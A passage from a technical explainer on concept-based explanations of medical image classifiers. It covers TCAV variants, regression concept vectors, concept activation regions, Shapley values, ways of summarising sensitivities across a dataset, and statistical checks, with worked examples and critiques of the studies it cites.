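Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the veil example, the average slope between 0 and 5 is about 0.0987, and five times that gives the correct contribution of 0.493. If the baseline differs from the image only along the CAV, the formula reduces to $h(a) - h(a')$, and the analyst needs no gradients.

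The result depends on the baseline. Schrouff and colleagues tried black and white images, activations that give a neutral prediction, and activations with some or all of the concept removed. For the last layer of a classifier with two diagnoses, they show that the neutral baseline gives

$$\text{contribution} = \left(\frac{v_C \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}\right)^2 (p - 0.5)$$

where *w* is the list of weights in that layer and *p* is the predicted probability. Nothing in this formula measures how much of the concept is in the image. If two moles both had a melanoma probability of 0.9, streaks would receive the same contribution in each, even if one mole had none. Because of the square, reversing the CAV so that it pointed away from streaks would not change the score either. To find out what the streaks in a particular mole did, the analyst needs a baseline that removes them.

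### Tests of the integrated method

Schrouff and colleagues first tested the method on images where they knew which concepts mattered. They trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and coloured the bars red or green independently of direction. The network classified every test image correctly, but its activations also contained information about colour, so the researchers could fit a colour CAV. Colour was significant in two of the three layers under the usual TCAV test. The integrated scores for colour were close to zero, while those for orientation were about 50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal ones.

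For a harder test, they used BAM, an existing set of images with objects pasted onto background scenes. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. An object concept should matter only to the network that names objects. When the researchers refitted the CAVs on resampled examples, the TCAV scores for irrelevant concepts tended to jump between 0 and 1, while the integrated scores stayed near zero.

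Integration may not explain all of this improvement. TCAV counts how many sensitivities are positive and ignores their sizes, whereas Schrouff and colleagues averaged the integrated scores. In the bar experiment, the ordinary sensitivities were already smaller for colour than for orientation, so averaging them might have solved part of the problem.

The method also needs many examples to fit a good CAV. Reducing the example images from 30 to 0.1 per value in the activation cut the gap between the scores for relevant and irrelevant concepts from 45% to 15%. Even the lower ratio would require 19,600 labelled images for a layer with 196,000 values. Adding altered copies of the examples, such as flipped or recoloured ones, helped in most layers.

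A score near zero is therefore hard to interpret. On photographs of basketball, the TCAV scores for perceived race and gender were 0.91 and 0.85, but the integrated scores were indistinguishable from those of CAVs fitted to shuffled labels. The network may have ignored both concepts, or the CAVs may have captured them too poorly to reveal any effect, since the linear classifier for race was only 75% accurate. Schrouff and colleagues caution that their results do not prove the network is unbiased.

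In a user study, 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners looked at 40 images and guessed whether a network would label each one a zebra. Participants without explanations were right 69% of the time. Those who saw only global explanations were right 65% of the time, and those who also saw the integrated scores for each image were right 82% of the time. On the 11 images the network got wrong, the integrated scores brought a smaller gain, from 68% to 74%, which could be due to chance.

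The 82% may overstate how well people understood the network. The local scores come from the network's output on the same image, so a participant who saw scores near zero for every concept could guess that the network had not answered "zebra". The poor result for global explanations is also hard to apply to quality assurance because, as Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge, the task was about single images, many of them unusual, and may not have suited global explanations.

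### Measurements such as nuclear area

Some medical concepts are a matter of degree. Pathologists examine how large and irregular the cell nuclei are, and a CAV that only separates "large" from "small" discards most of that information. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, instead fit a direction to the measurement itself:

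$$c(x) \approx v_C \cdot f_l(x)$$

where *c(x)* might be the average area of the nuclei in image *x*. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data, finds the $v_C$ with the smallest total squared error. The formula for sensitivity stays the same, and its sign now shows whether larger nuclei would raise or lower the tumour output. In work on retinal images, Graziani used the same method for the curvature, dilation and tortuosity of blood vessels.

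In their 2018 study, Graziani and colleagues examined a network that classified small patches of lymph node tissue as tumour or non-tumour with 92% accuracy. They fitted the vectors on 300 patches with outlined nuclei and computed sensitivity on another 300. Sensitivity was positive on 75% of the patches for contrast, a texture measure that is high when neighbouring pixels differ sharply. It was positive on only 10% for correlation, which is high when neighbouring pixels have similar values, so a higher correlation usually lowered the tumour output. They note that the result for contrast fits the grading guidelines, which treat unusually dark nuclei as abnormal.

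Analysts usually check the fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the measurement that the fitted direction explains. The fit was poor for some measures of nuclear shape. For the Euler number, which reflects holes in an outline, $R^2$ was unstable and averaged almost zero, so the vector may have been little more than a random direction. An analyst should check $R^2$ before computing a sensitivity, because a sensitivity along a poorly fitted vector can still be computed and will look like any other.

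She should also compute it on images she did not use for fitting. The 2020 paper by Graziani and colleagues uses sets of about 30 or more measured images. With 196,000 numbers per activation, least squares can usually match 30 measurements exactly, even if they are random. To prevent this, the researchers average each grid in the layer into one number, which would reduce 196,000 numbers to 1,000. They also test a penalty on large weights:

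$$v_C = \arg\min_v \left( \sum_x \big(c(x) - v \cdot f_l(x)\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert v \rVert^2 \right)$$

A larger $\lambda$ means a stronger penalty. These changes made the vectors more accurate, but averaging the grids discards the feature's position in the image.

In *An interpretable semi-supervised framework for patch-based classification of breast cancer*, El Shawi, Kilanava and Sakr (2022) applied the method to another network and found that texture measures correlated with its output, but measures of nuclear size and shape did not. In the 2018 study, the scores for nuclear area were statistically significant. The two networks may use different features, but the difference in results could also come from the measurements, since El Shawi and colleagues took theirs from only 100 patches cut from five images.

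### Concepts without a straight boundary

CAVs and regression concept vectors both assume that a concept lies in one direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that nothing in a classifier's training guarantees this. Their example is a network that recognises tigers, zebras, lions and cows. If each animal's activations cluster at one corner of a square, with tigers and zebras at opposite corners, a straight line can separate any two of the animals, but none can separate the striped animals from the plain ones. The same could happen with streaks if their activations differed between melanomas and naevi.

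Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore describe a concept by a region instead of a direction. They start from the concept density, which is an activation's average closeness to the examples with the concept minus its average closeness to those without it:

$$\rho_C(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(a, a_n^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(a, a_n^{-})$$

The function $\kappa$ is usually 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A classifier that uses $\kappa$ to measure closeness can draw a curved boundary around the region where the concept is present.

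Tests of the method used handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of birds, with 200 examples that contained each concept and 200 that didn't. The curved boundaries identified concepts in new examples better than flat ones did, especially in the later layers. For the birds, average accuracy in the last layer before the output was 93%.

For a dataset, Crabbé and van der Schaar report the TCAR score, the share of a class's examples whose activations fall inside the concept's region. Unlike the TCAV score, it uses no gradient of the output, so it measures how often the concept is present rather than whether it influences the output.

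In their main comparison, Crabbé and van der Schaar calculated how closely the TCAR and TCAV scores followed the true share of examples with the concept. TCAR's correlations were 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. They conclude that TCAR gives better global explanations, but the true share only measures how often the concept is present. A classifier may be very sensitive to a veil in a group of moles that rarely have one, so a TCAV score that differs from the true share is not necessarily wrong.

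Their medical example has the same limitation. They trained a network on the records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict which of them would die of it. From the network's activations, they could identify each grade of cancer with 90% to 100% accuracy. But doctors calculate the grade from two Gleason scores, which the network had received as inputs. The result shows that the activations contained information about the grade, but not that the network's predictions depended on it.

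To measure influence, they suggest replacing the CAV with the gradient of the concept density:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \nabla \rho_C(a) \cdot \nabla h(a)$$

The direction towards the concept can now vary from image to image. However, if an activation lies far from all the examples, the density around it is almost flat, so the activation's sensitivity will be close to zero even if the concept matters to the classifier.

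### Dividing the output among several concepts

Removing concepts one at a time can understate their importance when they overlap. Suppose a mole has a veil and irregular streaks, and the melanoma output is 0.1 with neither, 0.8 with either one alone and 0.9 with both. Removing either one lowers the output by only 0.1, but removing both lowers it by 0.8.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by averaging a concept's effect over every combination of the others. The veil adds 0.7 when it comes first and 0.1 when the streaks are already there, so its Shapley value is 0.4. The streaks also get 0.4, and the two values add up to 0.8. For *n* concepts, the formula is

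$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \binom{n-1}{k}^{-1} \sum_{|S|=k,\; i \notin S} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where *v(S)* is the output when only the concepts in the set *S* remain.

In *Explain Any Pathological Concept*, Xu, Hou and Chen (2025) used Shapley values to compare UNI, CONCH and Virchow, three pathology foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge collections of tissue images for use in many tasks. They left each model unchanged and trained only a small final layer to distinguish normal colon tissue from adenoma, a benign growth that can become cancerous. Each "concept" is a single outlined piece of an image, such as a cell or gland, so the values for different images are hard to combine unless the analyst groups the pieces by type.

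The average image had 286 cells, four glands or similar units, and two larger regions. The cells alone can be shown or hidden in about $10^{86}$ combinations. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a small surrogate network to predict each foundation model's output from a list of which pieces were visible, and estimated the Shapley values from a random sample of combinations.

They then removed the pieces in order of importance and recorded how much the prediction changed. A high deletion score means the prediction changed little even after many removals, which suggests that the model relied on many pieces instead of a few.

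| Model | Accuracy: cells | Accuracy: glands | Accuracy: regions | Deletion: cells | Deletion: glands | Deletion: regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 2.02% | 86.78% | 97.14% | 88.04% | 47.74% | 47.76% |
| CONCH | 8.33% | 98.21% | 99.04% | 80.54% | 74.31% | 61.80% |
| Virchow | 3.09% | 87.14% | 94.16% | 74.51% | 43.93% | 30.56% |

Virchow had the lowest deletion score at every level. Xu and colleagues conclude from this that Virchow depends more on single pieces of an image, while UNI and CONCH combine several. The conclusion is plausible for glands but weaker for regions, because an image with two regions allows only two removals.

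The cell results are much harder to accept. Accuracy at this level was between 2% and 8%, while guessing would be right about half the time. Xu and colleagues attribute this to missing context, but a lack of information should push accuracy towards 50%, not zero. Perhaps masking made the tissue look unlike the training images, and the classifiers gave nearly all of the masked images the same wrong label. The Shapley values for cells would then explain the effect of the masking instead of the original diagnosis. UNI's deletion score of 88% may only mean that removing one cell out of 286 changes very little.

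### Access to the classifier and errors in the average

The choice of measure also depends on how much of the classifier the analyst can inspect.

| Measure | Access needed | Error passed on to an average |
|---|---|---|
| Presence score | Activations at one layer | False and missed detections |
| Concept sensitivity | Activations and gradients | Values near zero where the output has levelled off, often for the most confident diagnoses |
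| Contribution along a CAV | Activations, plus gradients at many points or a way to insert altered activations | Bias from an unsuitable baseline |
| Regression concept vector | Activations and gradients | Mistakes in measuring the feature, or a poor fit |
| Concept activation region | Activations, plus gradients for sensitivity | False and missed detections, especially on images unlike the examples |
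| Concept Shapley value | Outputs for altered images | Reactions to the masking, and errors in any surrogate network |

A hospital that buys a finished classifier may see only its outputs. It could still estimate Shapley values by masking parts of its own images, but it would need the manufacturer's help to use any of the other measures. For a developer with full access, sensitivity takes little compute, because the gradient for each image and diagnosis can be reused for every concept at the same layer.

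More images will reduce random errors, such as the sampling noise in Shapley values, but not the errors listed in the table, which can affect many images in the same way.

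## Combining the measurements across a dataset

The formula an analyst uses to combine measurements can change which concept seems to matter most. She has little established practice to follow because medical imaging researchers more often explain single predictions, as Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) note in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*.

### Four summaries of the same numbers

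Let $s_i$ be the concept sensitivity for image *i*, and let *n* be the number of images of one diagnosis in the probe set. Kim and colleagues condense these values into the TCAV score, the share that are positive:

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of images with } s_i > 0}{n}$$

The score keeps the direction of the effect and discards its size, so a sensitivity of 0.0001 counts as much as one of 10. Kim and colleagues mention that an analyst could use a measure that includes the size. The simplest is the signed mean:

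$$\text{signed mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

This gives the net effect over the whole class, but positive and negative values cancel. The mean absolute value prevents that by dropping the signs:

$$\text{mean absolute value} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert s_i \rvert$$

The mean absolute sensitivity measures how strongly the classifier's output responds to a concept on average, but not whether the concept counts for or against the diagnosis. Because it can never be negative, even a meaningless concept activation vector (CAV) will usually score above zero, so the analyst needs the scores of some random CAVs for comparison.

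The full distribution gives the share of images at or below every possible value *t*:

$$F(t) = \frac{\text{number of images with } s_i \le t}{n}$$

In practice, the analyst would draw the distribution of values as a histogram. She can calculate the other three summaries from it, and it loses only the link between each value and its image. She should store that link separately so she can look at the images behind an odd value.

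Suppose a probe set contains ten melanomas, and the analyst measures sensitivity to a blue-whitish veil, ink and hair.

| Concept | Sensitivities | TCAV score | Signed mean | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veil | +0.10 in all ten | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ink | −0.05 in eight, +0.70 in two | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Hair | +0.50 in five, −0.50 in five | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

The TCAV score ranks the veil first and ink last. The signed mean ties the veil with ink and makes the classifier appear to ignore hair. The mean absolute value ranks hair first and the veil last. All of these figures are correct, but none shows that in two images the output responds seven times as strongly to ink as to the veil. A histogram would show those two images as a separate bar at 0.70, and the analyst could open them to see what they have in common.

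Reporting a standard deviation beside the mean only partly helps. Ink has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.30, but a concept with +0.40 in five images and −0.20 in the other five would have the same mean and standard deviation. In a probe set of thousands, two unusual images would hardly affect any of the averages.

Comparing sensitivities between concepts also assumes that a step of the same length along each CAV is an equally large change in the concept. Suppose the presence scores across the probe set have a standard deviation of 4 for the veil and 0.5 for ink. If both concepts have a mean sensitivity of 0.10, a difference of one standard deviation would change the output by about 0.40 for the veil and 0.05 for ink. Multiplying each mean by the standard deviation of that concept's presence scores makes the two sensitivities more comparable.

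The classifier's sensitivity to ink is defined even for a mole without ink, where it estimates the effect of adding a little. To measure the effect of ink that is already present, the analyst should summarise the inked images separately or use contributions, which the same four formulas can also summarise.

### The retinopathy scores

Kim and colleagues' study of diabetic retinopathy was an early comparison of such a summary with medical knowledge. Doctors grade the disease by signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the eye) and scars from laser treatment. For grade 4, the most severe, the TCAV scores were high for signs doctors associate with that grade and low for one they do not. For grade 1, the scores were high for microaneurysms, as doctors would expect.

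The mismatch was the aneurysm sign, which Kim and colleagues label HMA. It was more common in grade 2 images but also scored fairly high for grade 1. They describe that score as consistent with the classifier's tendency to rate grade 1 eyes as grade 2.

The connection is weaker than it first seems. The TCAV score for grade 1 uses the gradient of the grade 1 output, so a high score means that HMA tends to raise that output. On its own, this would make the correct grade more likely. HMA could push an eye from grade 1 to grade 2 only if it raised the grade 2 output by more, which an analyst could check by computing

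$$v_C \cdot \nabla (h_2 - h_1)$$

on the grade 1 images, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the outputs for the two grades. She could then compare the eyes that the classifier graded correctly with those it moved up to grade 2. Kim and colleagues report neither calculation.

The scores also depend on which signs are included. Kim and colleagues fitted relative CAVs, which separate images of one concept from images of the others under study, rather than from random images. This helps to distinguish related signs, but adding or removing a sign could change the scores of the rest.

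"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" guards against meaningless concept activation vectors (CAVs) by fitting each one many times, typically 500, with a different batch of comparison images each time. A t-test then checks whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5. In the paper's experiments on everyday photographs, this filtered out a "dotted" concept that had scored high for zebras in one layer.

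The test has two weaknesses as a filter for medical concepts. Hair in the ten-image example has a TCAV score of exactly 0.5, so an analyst relying on the test would discard it as unrelated to the diagnosis, even though the output responds more strongly to hair than to the veil. With enough runs, a trivial difference from 0.5 can also become statistically significant. If the scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean of 0.52 over 500 independent runs would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. An analyst should therefore report the score along with the test result.

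### Mean contributions for breast cancer slides

In *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*, Sun, Tessier and colleagues (2025) summarised a classifier by its mean concept contributions. Their model, Concept MIL, classifies microscope slides of lymph nodes by whether they contain breast cancer that has spread. They trained and tested it on Camelyon16, a public collection of 399 slides.

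A slide is too large for a network to process in one piece, so the researchers cut it into small patches. One branch of the model selects the 20 patches that seem most important. CONCH, one of the pathology foundation models that Xu and colleagues compared, then scores how well each patch matches the descriptions of 13 concepts. GPT-4o proposed the concepts and a pathologist revised them. The raw tumour score is a sum of concept contributions and a constant *b*:

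$$\text{raw score} = b + \sum_{c} \kappa_c, \qquad \kappa_c = w_c\,\beta_c \sum_{j=1}^{20} f_{jc}$$

Here $f_{jc}$ is the match between patch *j* and concept *c*, $\beta_c$ is a weight that the model calculates for each slide, and $w_c$ is a weight that stays the same for all slides.

The contributions on each slide plus a constant add up to the raw score, so their means over a class plus the same constant add up to the mean raw score. The signed mean therefore suits this kind of model, because an analyst can state how much of the average tumour score came from each concept, which TCAV scores would not allow.

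The concepts with the highest mean contributions on the tumour slides included a high nuclear-to-cytoplasmic ratio (nuclei that take up much of the cell), disorganised cells and nuclear pleomorphism (nuclei of varied size and shape). A pathologist confirmed that these are important signs of a tumour. The pathologist also expected every tumour concept to lower the score on normal slides, but the results only partly matched this expectation. Sun and colleagues name the leading concepts for Camelyon16 but chart the means only for a second model, trained on prostate biopsies, so readers cannot compare the sizes of the Camelyon16 means.

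Overlapping concepts make the ranking harder to interpret. The list includes both "large nuclei" and "enlarged nuclei". If each contributed 0.3, each would rank below a concept that contributed 0.4, although together they would contribute more. The list also includes "tumour cells", which is close to the diagnosis itself.

The concepts also explain only part of the decision, because the branch that selects the patches uses ordinary image features. When Sun and colleagues trained the concept branch without the patch-selection branch, the AUC on Camelyon16 fell from 0.916 to 0.688. The mean contributions describe how the model uses the 20 patches, but not how it selects them. Reassuringly, 87.1% of the selected patches lay inside tumour regions.

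CONCH can also match patches to the wrong concept. In an early experiment, it matched patches of fat cells to the description "fibrous tissue". The researchers therefore had a pathologist check five high-scoring patches for each concept and removed the concepts that failed.

Sun and colleagues compared the model with three pathologists on ten slides from each collection. Each pathologist looked at the selected patches and chose the five most important concepts. On Camelyon16, the model's top five concepts overlapped with the three pathologists' choices by 38%, 55% and 53%, while the pathologists' choices overlapped with one another by 60% to 65%. Two random choices of five from the list of 13 concepts would overlap by 38% on average, so the model's agreement with one pathologist was no better than chance. For the prostate model, which had 14 concepts, the average agreement was 36%, also the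 level expected by chance.

Counting how often each concept was chosen gave a more favourable result. On the Camelyon16 tumour slides, the model and the pathologists shared three of their five most frequent concepts. Two random lists of five would share at least three concepts about a quarter of the time.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much the full distributions of a concept's contributions differ between tumour and normal slides, and is 0 when they are identical. It averaged 0.326 across the Camelyon16 concepts. Some difference is unavoidable, because the contributions make up the score and an accurate classifier must give tumour slides higher scores than normal ones. The divergence is therefore more useful for comparing concepts within one model than as proof that the explanation is good.

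### Summaries in the form of rules

An average treats each concept separately, but a diagnosis may depend on a combination, such as streaks together with an irregular pigment network. Rules can express such combinations. *Using Causal Analysis for Conceptual Deep Learning Explanation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) derives them for a classifier of chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, covering three diagnoses: an enlarged heart, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and oedema (fluid in the lung).

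As with XpertXAI, the concept labels came from the radiologists' reports. For each concept, Singla and colleagues then looked for the hidden units, or single values within a layer, that best predicted it. They fitted a linear classifier with a penalty on the total size of its weights:

$$\min_{\beta_k} \sum_x \ell\big(\beta_k, x\big) + \lambda \lVert \beta_k \rVert_1$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error for concept *k* on image *x*. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. The units with non-zero weights are the concept units. They often made sense to the eye: for a blunt costophrenic angle, a sign of effusion in the lower corner of the lung, the relevant units all responded to the lower lobes.

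To find out whether these units affected the diagnosis, the researchers applied mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. For each X-ray *x*, a generative network produced an altered version $x'$ designed to reverse the classifier's decision. They then ran the original X-ray through the classifier again, but gave the concept units the values they had for the altered one. The resulting change is the indirect effect:

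$$\text{indirect effect} = \text{average of}\left[\frac{f(\text{concept units from } x',\ \text{other units from } x)}{f(x)} - 1\right]$$

Suppose the output for effusion is 0.90 on the original X-ray and 0.09 on the altered one. If replacing the units for the blunt angle lowers the output to 0.60, the indirect effect is 0.60/0.90 − 1, or about −33%. The direct effect comes from leaving the concept units at their original values and changing all the others.

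The total effect of the altered X-rays was 0.97 for an enlarged heart, 0.89 for effusion and 0.96 for oedema. The formula would give a negative number when the output falls, so the published figures are probably absolute values. They suggest that the alterations usually reversed the decision.

Ranking the concepts by indirect effect produced the same top ten as ranking them by TCAV sensitivity, in a slightly different order. Replacing randomly chosen units had little effect, so the ranking was unlikely to be due to chance. But some units belonged to several concepts, and replacing them for one concept also changed the others. The indirect effects therefore do not add up to the total effect, and some of the effect measured for one concept may come from another.

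Finally, the researchers trained a decision tree to reproduce the classifier's outputs from the concept scores. The tree reaches a diagnosis through a short series of yes-or-no questions. They measured its recall, the share of positive cases that the tree also labelled positive. Recall rose as they added the most important concepts and fell when they added less relevant ones. They show this as a curve and give no single figure for how often the tree and the classifier agreed.

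Recall alone would be a poor measure of agreement in any case. If the classifier detects effusion in 200 of 1,000 X-rays and the tree detects it in 400, including all of those 200, recall is 100%. Yet the two agree on only 800 X-rays, or 80%. An analyst should report the overall rate of agreement on held-out images:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{number of images where tree and classifier give the same diagnosis}}{n}$$

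A researcher who uses a decision tree to approximate the classifier should also report their agreement separately for each diagnosis, because when a disease is rare, a tree that always predicts "no" would agree with the classifier most of the time.

Later researchers have built on both parts of this approach. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models*, turn the units of a network's last layer into the terms of logic rules and use causal tests to link them to visual concepts. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes how to include mediation analysis in training, so that the concepts a network activates are the ones that cause its output.

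### Formulas built from sufficient sets of concepts

Another kind of rule starts from single images. *Beyond Local Explanations* (2025) describes a method that needs only a classifier's outputs and a map of the named parts in each image. It searches each image for small sets of parts that preserve at least 95% of the original score when everything else is blurred. Each set is a minimal sufficient explanation, and one image may have several.

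To combine them, the program repeatedly selects the set that covers the most images not yet covered, until none remain. Suppose a classifier recognises six melanomas, and the search finds that a veil is enough in images 1 to 4, streaks with an irregular network in images 4 and 5, and ink in image 6. The program selects the veil first because it covers four images, then adds the other two sets for the remaining images. The summary is

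$$\text{veil} \;\lor\; (\text{streaks} \land \text{irregular network}) \;\lor\; \text{ink}$$

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". This form is a monotone disjunctive normal form: a list of alternatives, each made up of concepts that must be present.

Ink has its own entry in the formula even though it matters in only one of the six images, whereas an average over all six would have diluted it. This advantage is lost if the analyst keeps only the rules that cover the most images. The formula also cannot express "not", so it cannot describe a classifier that calls a mole benign because the mole has no veil or streaks.

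The researchers tested the method on photographs of cars, birds and everyday scenes. They measured test coverage, the share of new images with a minimal sufficient explanation that matched one of the rules. Coverage reached 99.3% on a collection of car photographs. It was lower on indoor and outdoor scenes, where one rule for kitchens covered 15% of the training images but only 3% of the test images.

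The result for cars is less impressive than it seems. The researchers labelled only nine parts, including the background, which allow at most 511 combinations, whereas the scenes had 150 concepts. Covering all the images of one car model took 17 rules. Classes in that collection have about 42 training images on average, so this is roughly one rule for every two or three images, which hardly shortens the description.

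High coverage also does not mean that the rules can classify images. A rule such as "wheel and door" could apply to almost any car, and *Beyond Local Explanations* states that its summaries are not classification rules. A later paper, *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026), describes formulas that, when satisfied, guarantee a high score from the classifier. An analyst who applies a rule to new patients should still measure how often it holds, because a veil that was enough for a high score in one melanoma may not be enough in another.

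Medical concepts are often present to different degrees, which a rule based only on presence or absence can't capture. *CFIRE* (2025) combines local explanations into a set of rules for each class, and these rules use ranges of values. With presence scores as the inputs, it could produce a rule such as "veil score between 0.6 and 1 and streak score between 0.4 and 1". An analyst would still have to test how far those limits could move without making the rule less accurate.

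### Asking questions of stored explanations

Fully describing a complex classifier can take thousands of rules. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) therefore keeps the local explanations in a database and lets users ask about them in ordinary English. A language model translates each question into a database query. The database counts the matching explanations, and a second language model turns the result into a sentence. The system also displays a few of the images the answer is based on.

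Vasu and Mangannavar trained the translating model on 50,000 artificial examples built from 24 question types, such as "what percentage of these images have both A and B?" They tested it on explanations of a classifier for everyday scenes. On 500 new questions of the same types, 95.2% of the model's queries returned the right result, compared with 74.4% for a program that matched fixed phrases. On another image collection with different object names, 89.6% of the model's queries were right.

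The model did much worse on questions with unfamiliar wording or structure, answering only 35% of 300 correctly. It failed on all ten rephrased comparisons and all seven questions with a double negative. Yet 99.3% of its queries ran without an error, because the model tends to treat an unfamiliar question as the closest familiar type. Vasu and Mangannavar call this graceful degradation. In a hospital it could be dangerous, because a user might receive a fluent and precise answer to a question she had not asked. Showing her the query in plain words before the answer would reduce that risk.

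A sentence can also mislead when its percentages come from few images. In one of their examples, the system reported that walls appear with sculptures in living rooms 80% of the time and sofas 60%. There were only 15 images, of which 12 had walls and 9 had sofas, so the 95% confidence interval for walls runs from about 55% to 93%.

The idea would suit a medical dataset if each row of the database recorded the image, patient, hospital, true diagnosis, classifier's diagnosis, concept, presence score and contribution. A quality officer could then ask how often ink raised the output in false alarms from one clinic. Vasu and Mangannavar have not tested GLARE on medical images, and it is unlikely to be more reliable than the explanations in its database.

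### When to summarise groups separately

The analyst should summarise the explanations for each true diagnosis separately, because the same feature can be normal in one diagnosis and suspicious in another. She also needs to state whether a "melanoma" group contains images of actual melanomas or images the classifier called melanoma. Kim and colleagues group images by their true label, so their summary for a class includes images the classifier got wrong.

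To understand errors, an analyst can group the images by both the true diagnosis and the classifier's answer. This gives four groups: detected melanomas, missed melanomas, correctly identified naevi and false alarms. Comparing missed melanomas with detected ones keeps the disease the same, whereas comparing all errors with all correct answers would mix missed melanomas with false alarms.

Some differences between these groups arise automatically. Missed melanomas have lower melanoma scores by definition, so if the contributions add up to the score, their total must be lower too. She can still learn which concepts account for the gap. Sensitivities have a similar problem when she calculates them from probabilities, which level off for confident diagnoses. If the errors lie near the decision threshold, the classifier will seem more sensitive to every concept in them unless she uses the raw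 score.

When the probe set includes images from more than one hospital or clinic, each site's results need a separate summary. In the ten-image example, hair had a signed mean of zero. If the five positive values came from one clinic and the five negative values from another, the separate means would be +0.50 and −0.50, and the analyst would know to look for a difference between the clinics' images or patients.

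A combined figure can mainly reflect the hospital with the most images. If the mean contribution of the concept "ink" is 0.02 on 900 images from one hospital and 0.40 on 100 images from another, the mean over all the images is 0.058. Averaging the two hospitals equally gives 0.21. Neither figure describes either hospital, so researchers should report each hospital's mean and number of images.

The same applies to patient groups when a concept may look different in them or when an error would do them particular harm. *CT-integrated pathophysiology-guided, clinically causal cognition-led interpretable lesion context characterization and risk reasoning* studied CT scans from patients who had lung tumours destroyed with heat. The researchers checked whether the relation between each concept and the predicted risk had a stable direction and slope across groups defined by age (under 70, or 70 and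 over), sex, chronic lung disease, tumour size, affected lobe and make of scanner. For example, a tumour closer to the lining of the lung should raise the predicted risk of a collapsed lung in every group.

Dividing the dataset into more groups increases the chance of a false discovery. With 20 concepts, four outcome groups and three hospitals, there are 240 summaries. If the analyst tests each one at the usual 5% level, about 12 will look significant even if no real effects exist. She should choose the main comparisons before looking at the results and treat any other finding as tentative until she has checked it on new images.

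### Measuring uncertainty by resampling

The bootstrap estimates how much a summary would change if the analyst had collected different images. She draws a new set of the same size from the probe set, returning each image after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all. She recalculates the summary, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

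In the ten-image example, the signed mean for ink is 0.10, but the bootstrap range runs from −0.05 to about 0.33. About one resample in nine includes neither of the two images with a sensitivity of 0.70, which gives a mean of −0.05. For hair, the range is −0.30 to 0.30. For the veil, it is 0.10 to 0.10 because every image has the same value. This range overstates the certainty, because the bootstrap only reuses images already in the probe set, and ten images cannot rule out melanomas with a very different value.

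Several images of the same patient count for less than the same number of images from different patients. If each patient has *m* images and the correlation between the measurements from one patient is *r*, the effective number of images is approximately

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\,r}$$

With six images per patient and a correlation of 0.5 between images of the same patient, 600 images have an effective sample size of about 171. The analyst should therefore resample patients instead of images, and include all the images of each selected patient.

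The CAV adds its own uncertainty, since it depends on the example images. Kim and colleagues' repeated fits cover part of this by changing the comparison images. They do not show whether a different group of patients would give the same score. To include both sources, each round of resampling should follow these steps:

1. Redraw the patients whose images define the concept, both with and without it, and fit a new CAV.
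2. Redraw the patients in the probe set, separately within each hospital if the summary compares hospitals.
3. Recalculate the sensitivities and every summary that will appear in the results.

Each round reuses the gradients for the probe images and recomputes only their products with the new CAV, which limits the computing required. To compare two groups, the analyst should record the difference between them in each round and report the range of those differences, because two groups can differ reliably even when their separate ranges overlap.

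If the probe set comes from three hospitals, resampling their patients shows how stable the summary is at those three, but not how it might change at a fourth, where the scanners, patients and habits of marking images may differ.

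## Checking that the summary is true of the classifier

A dataset-wide summary can look convincing even if some of its CAVs mean nothing or stand for the wrong feature. The analyst therefore tests the CAVs and their scores before she acts on them. She starts by comparing them against random images, because a concept that fails this test needs no further work.

### Comparison with random images

A CAV fitted to two random groups of images also has a TCAV score, so a score of 0.80 for rulers means little until the analyst knows what meaningless CAVs score. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, use the following procedure at each layer:

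1. Fit 30 CAVs for the concept, with the same concept images each time but a different random set of comparison images.
2. Fit random CAVs, each of which separates one random set of images from another.
3. Calculate the TCAV score of every CAV on the same class of images.
4. Compare the mean scores of the two groups with Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, and keep the concept if the p-value is below 0.01.

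The mean score of the random CAVs is the null score. It is usually close to 0.5, the fixed value that Kim and colleagues test against.

A t-test can find meaningless concepts significant. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021), Pfau, Young and colleagues applied Kim and colleagues' test to concepts that should have been irrelevant, such as colours for aprons and textures for great white sharks, and every one came out as significant. They explain that the scores of meaningless CAVs do not follow the bell curve that the test assumes, and that the test underestimates how much these scores vary.

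Reusing the same concept images in every run probably makes this worse. If 50 ordinary images happen to be slightly darker than average, all the CAVs fitted to them will point partly towards darkness and give similar scores. This agreement between runs then produces a tiny p-value for a set of images with nothing meaningful in common. *α-TCAV* (2026) also treats the concept images as a source of randomness.

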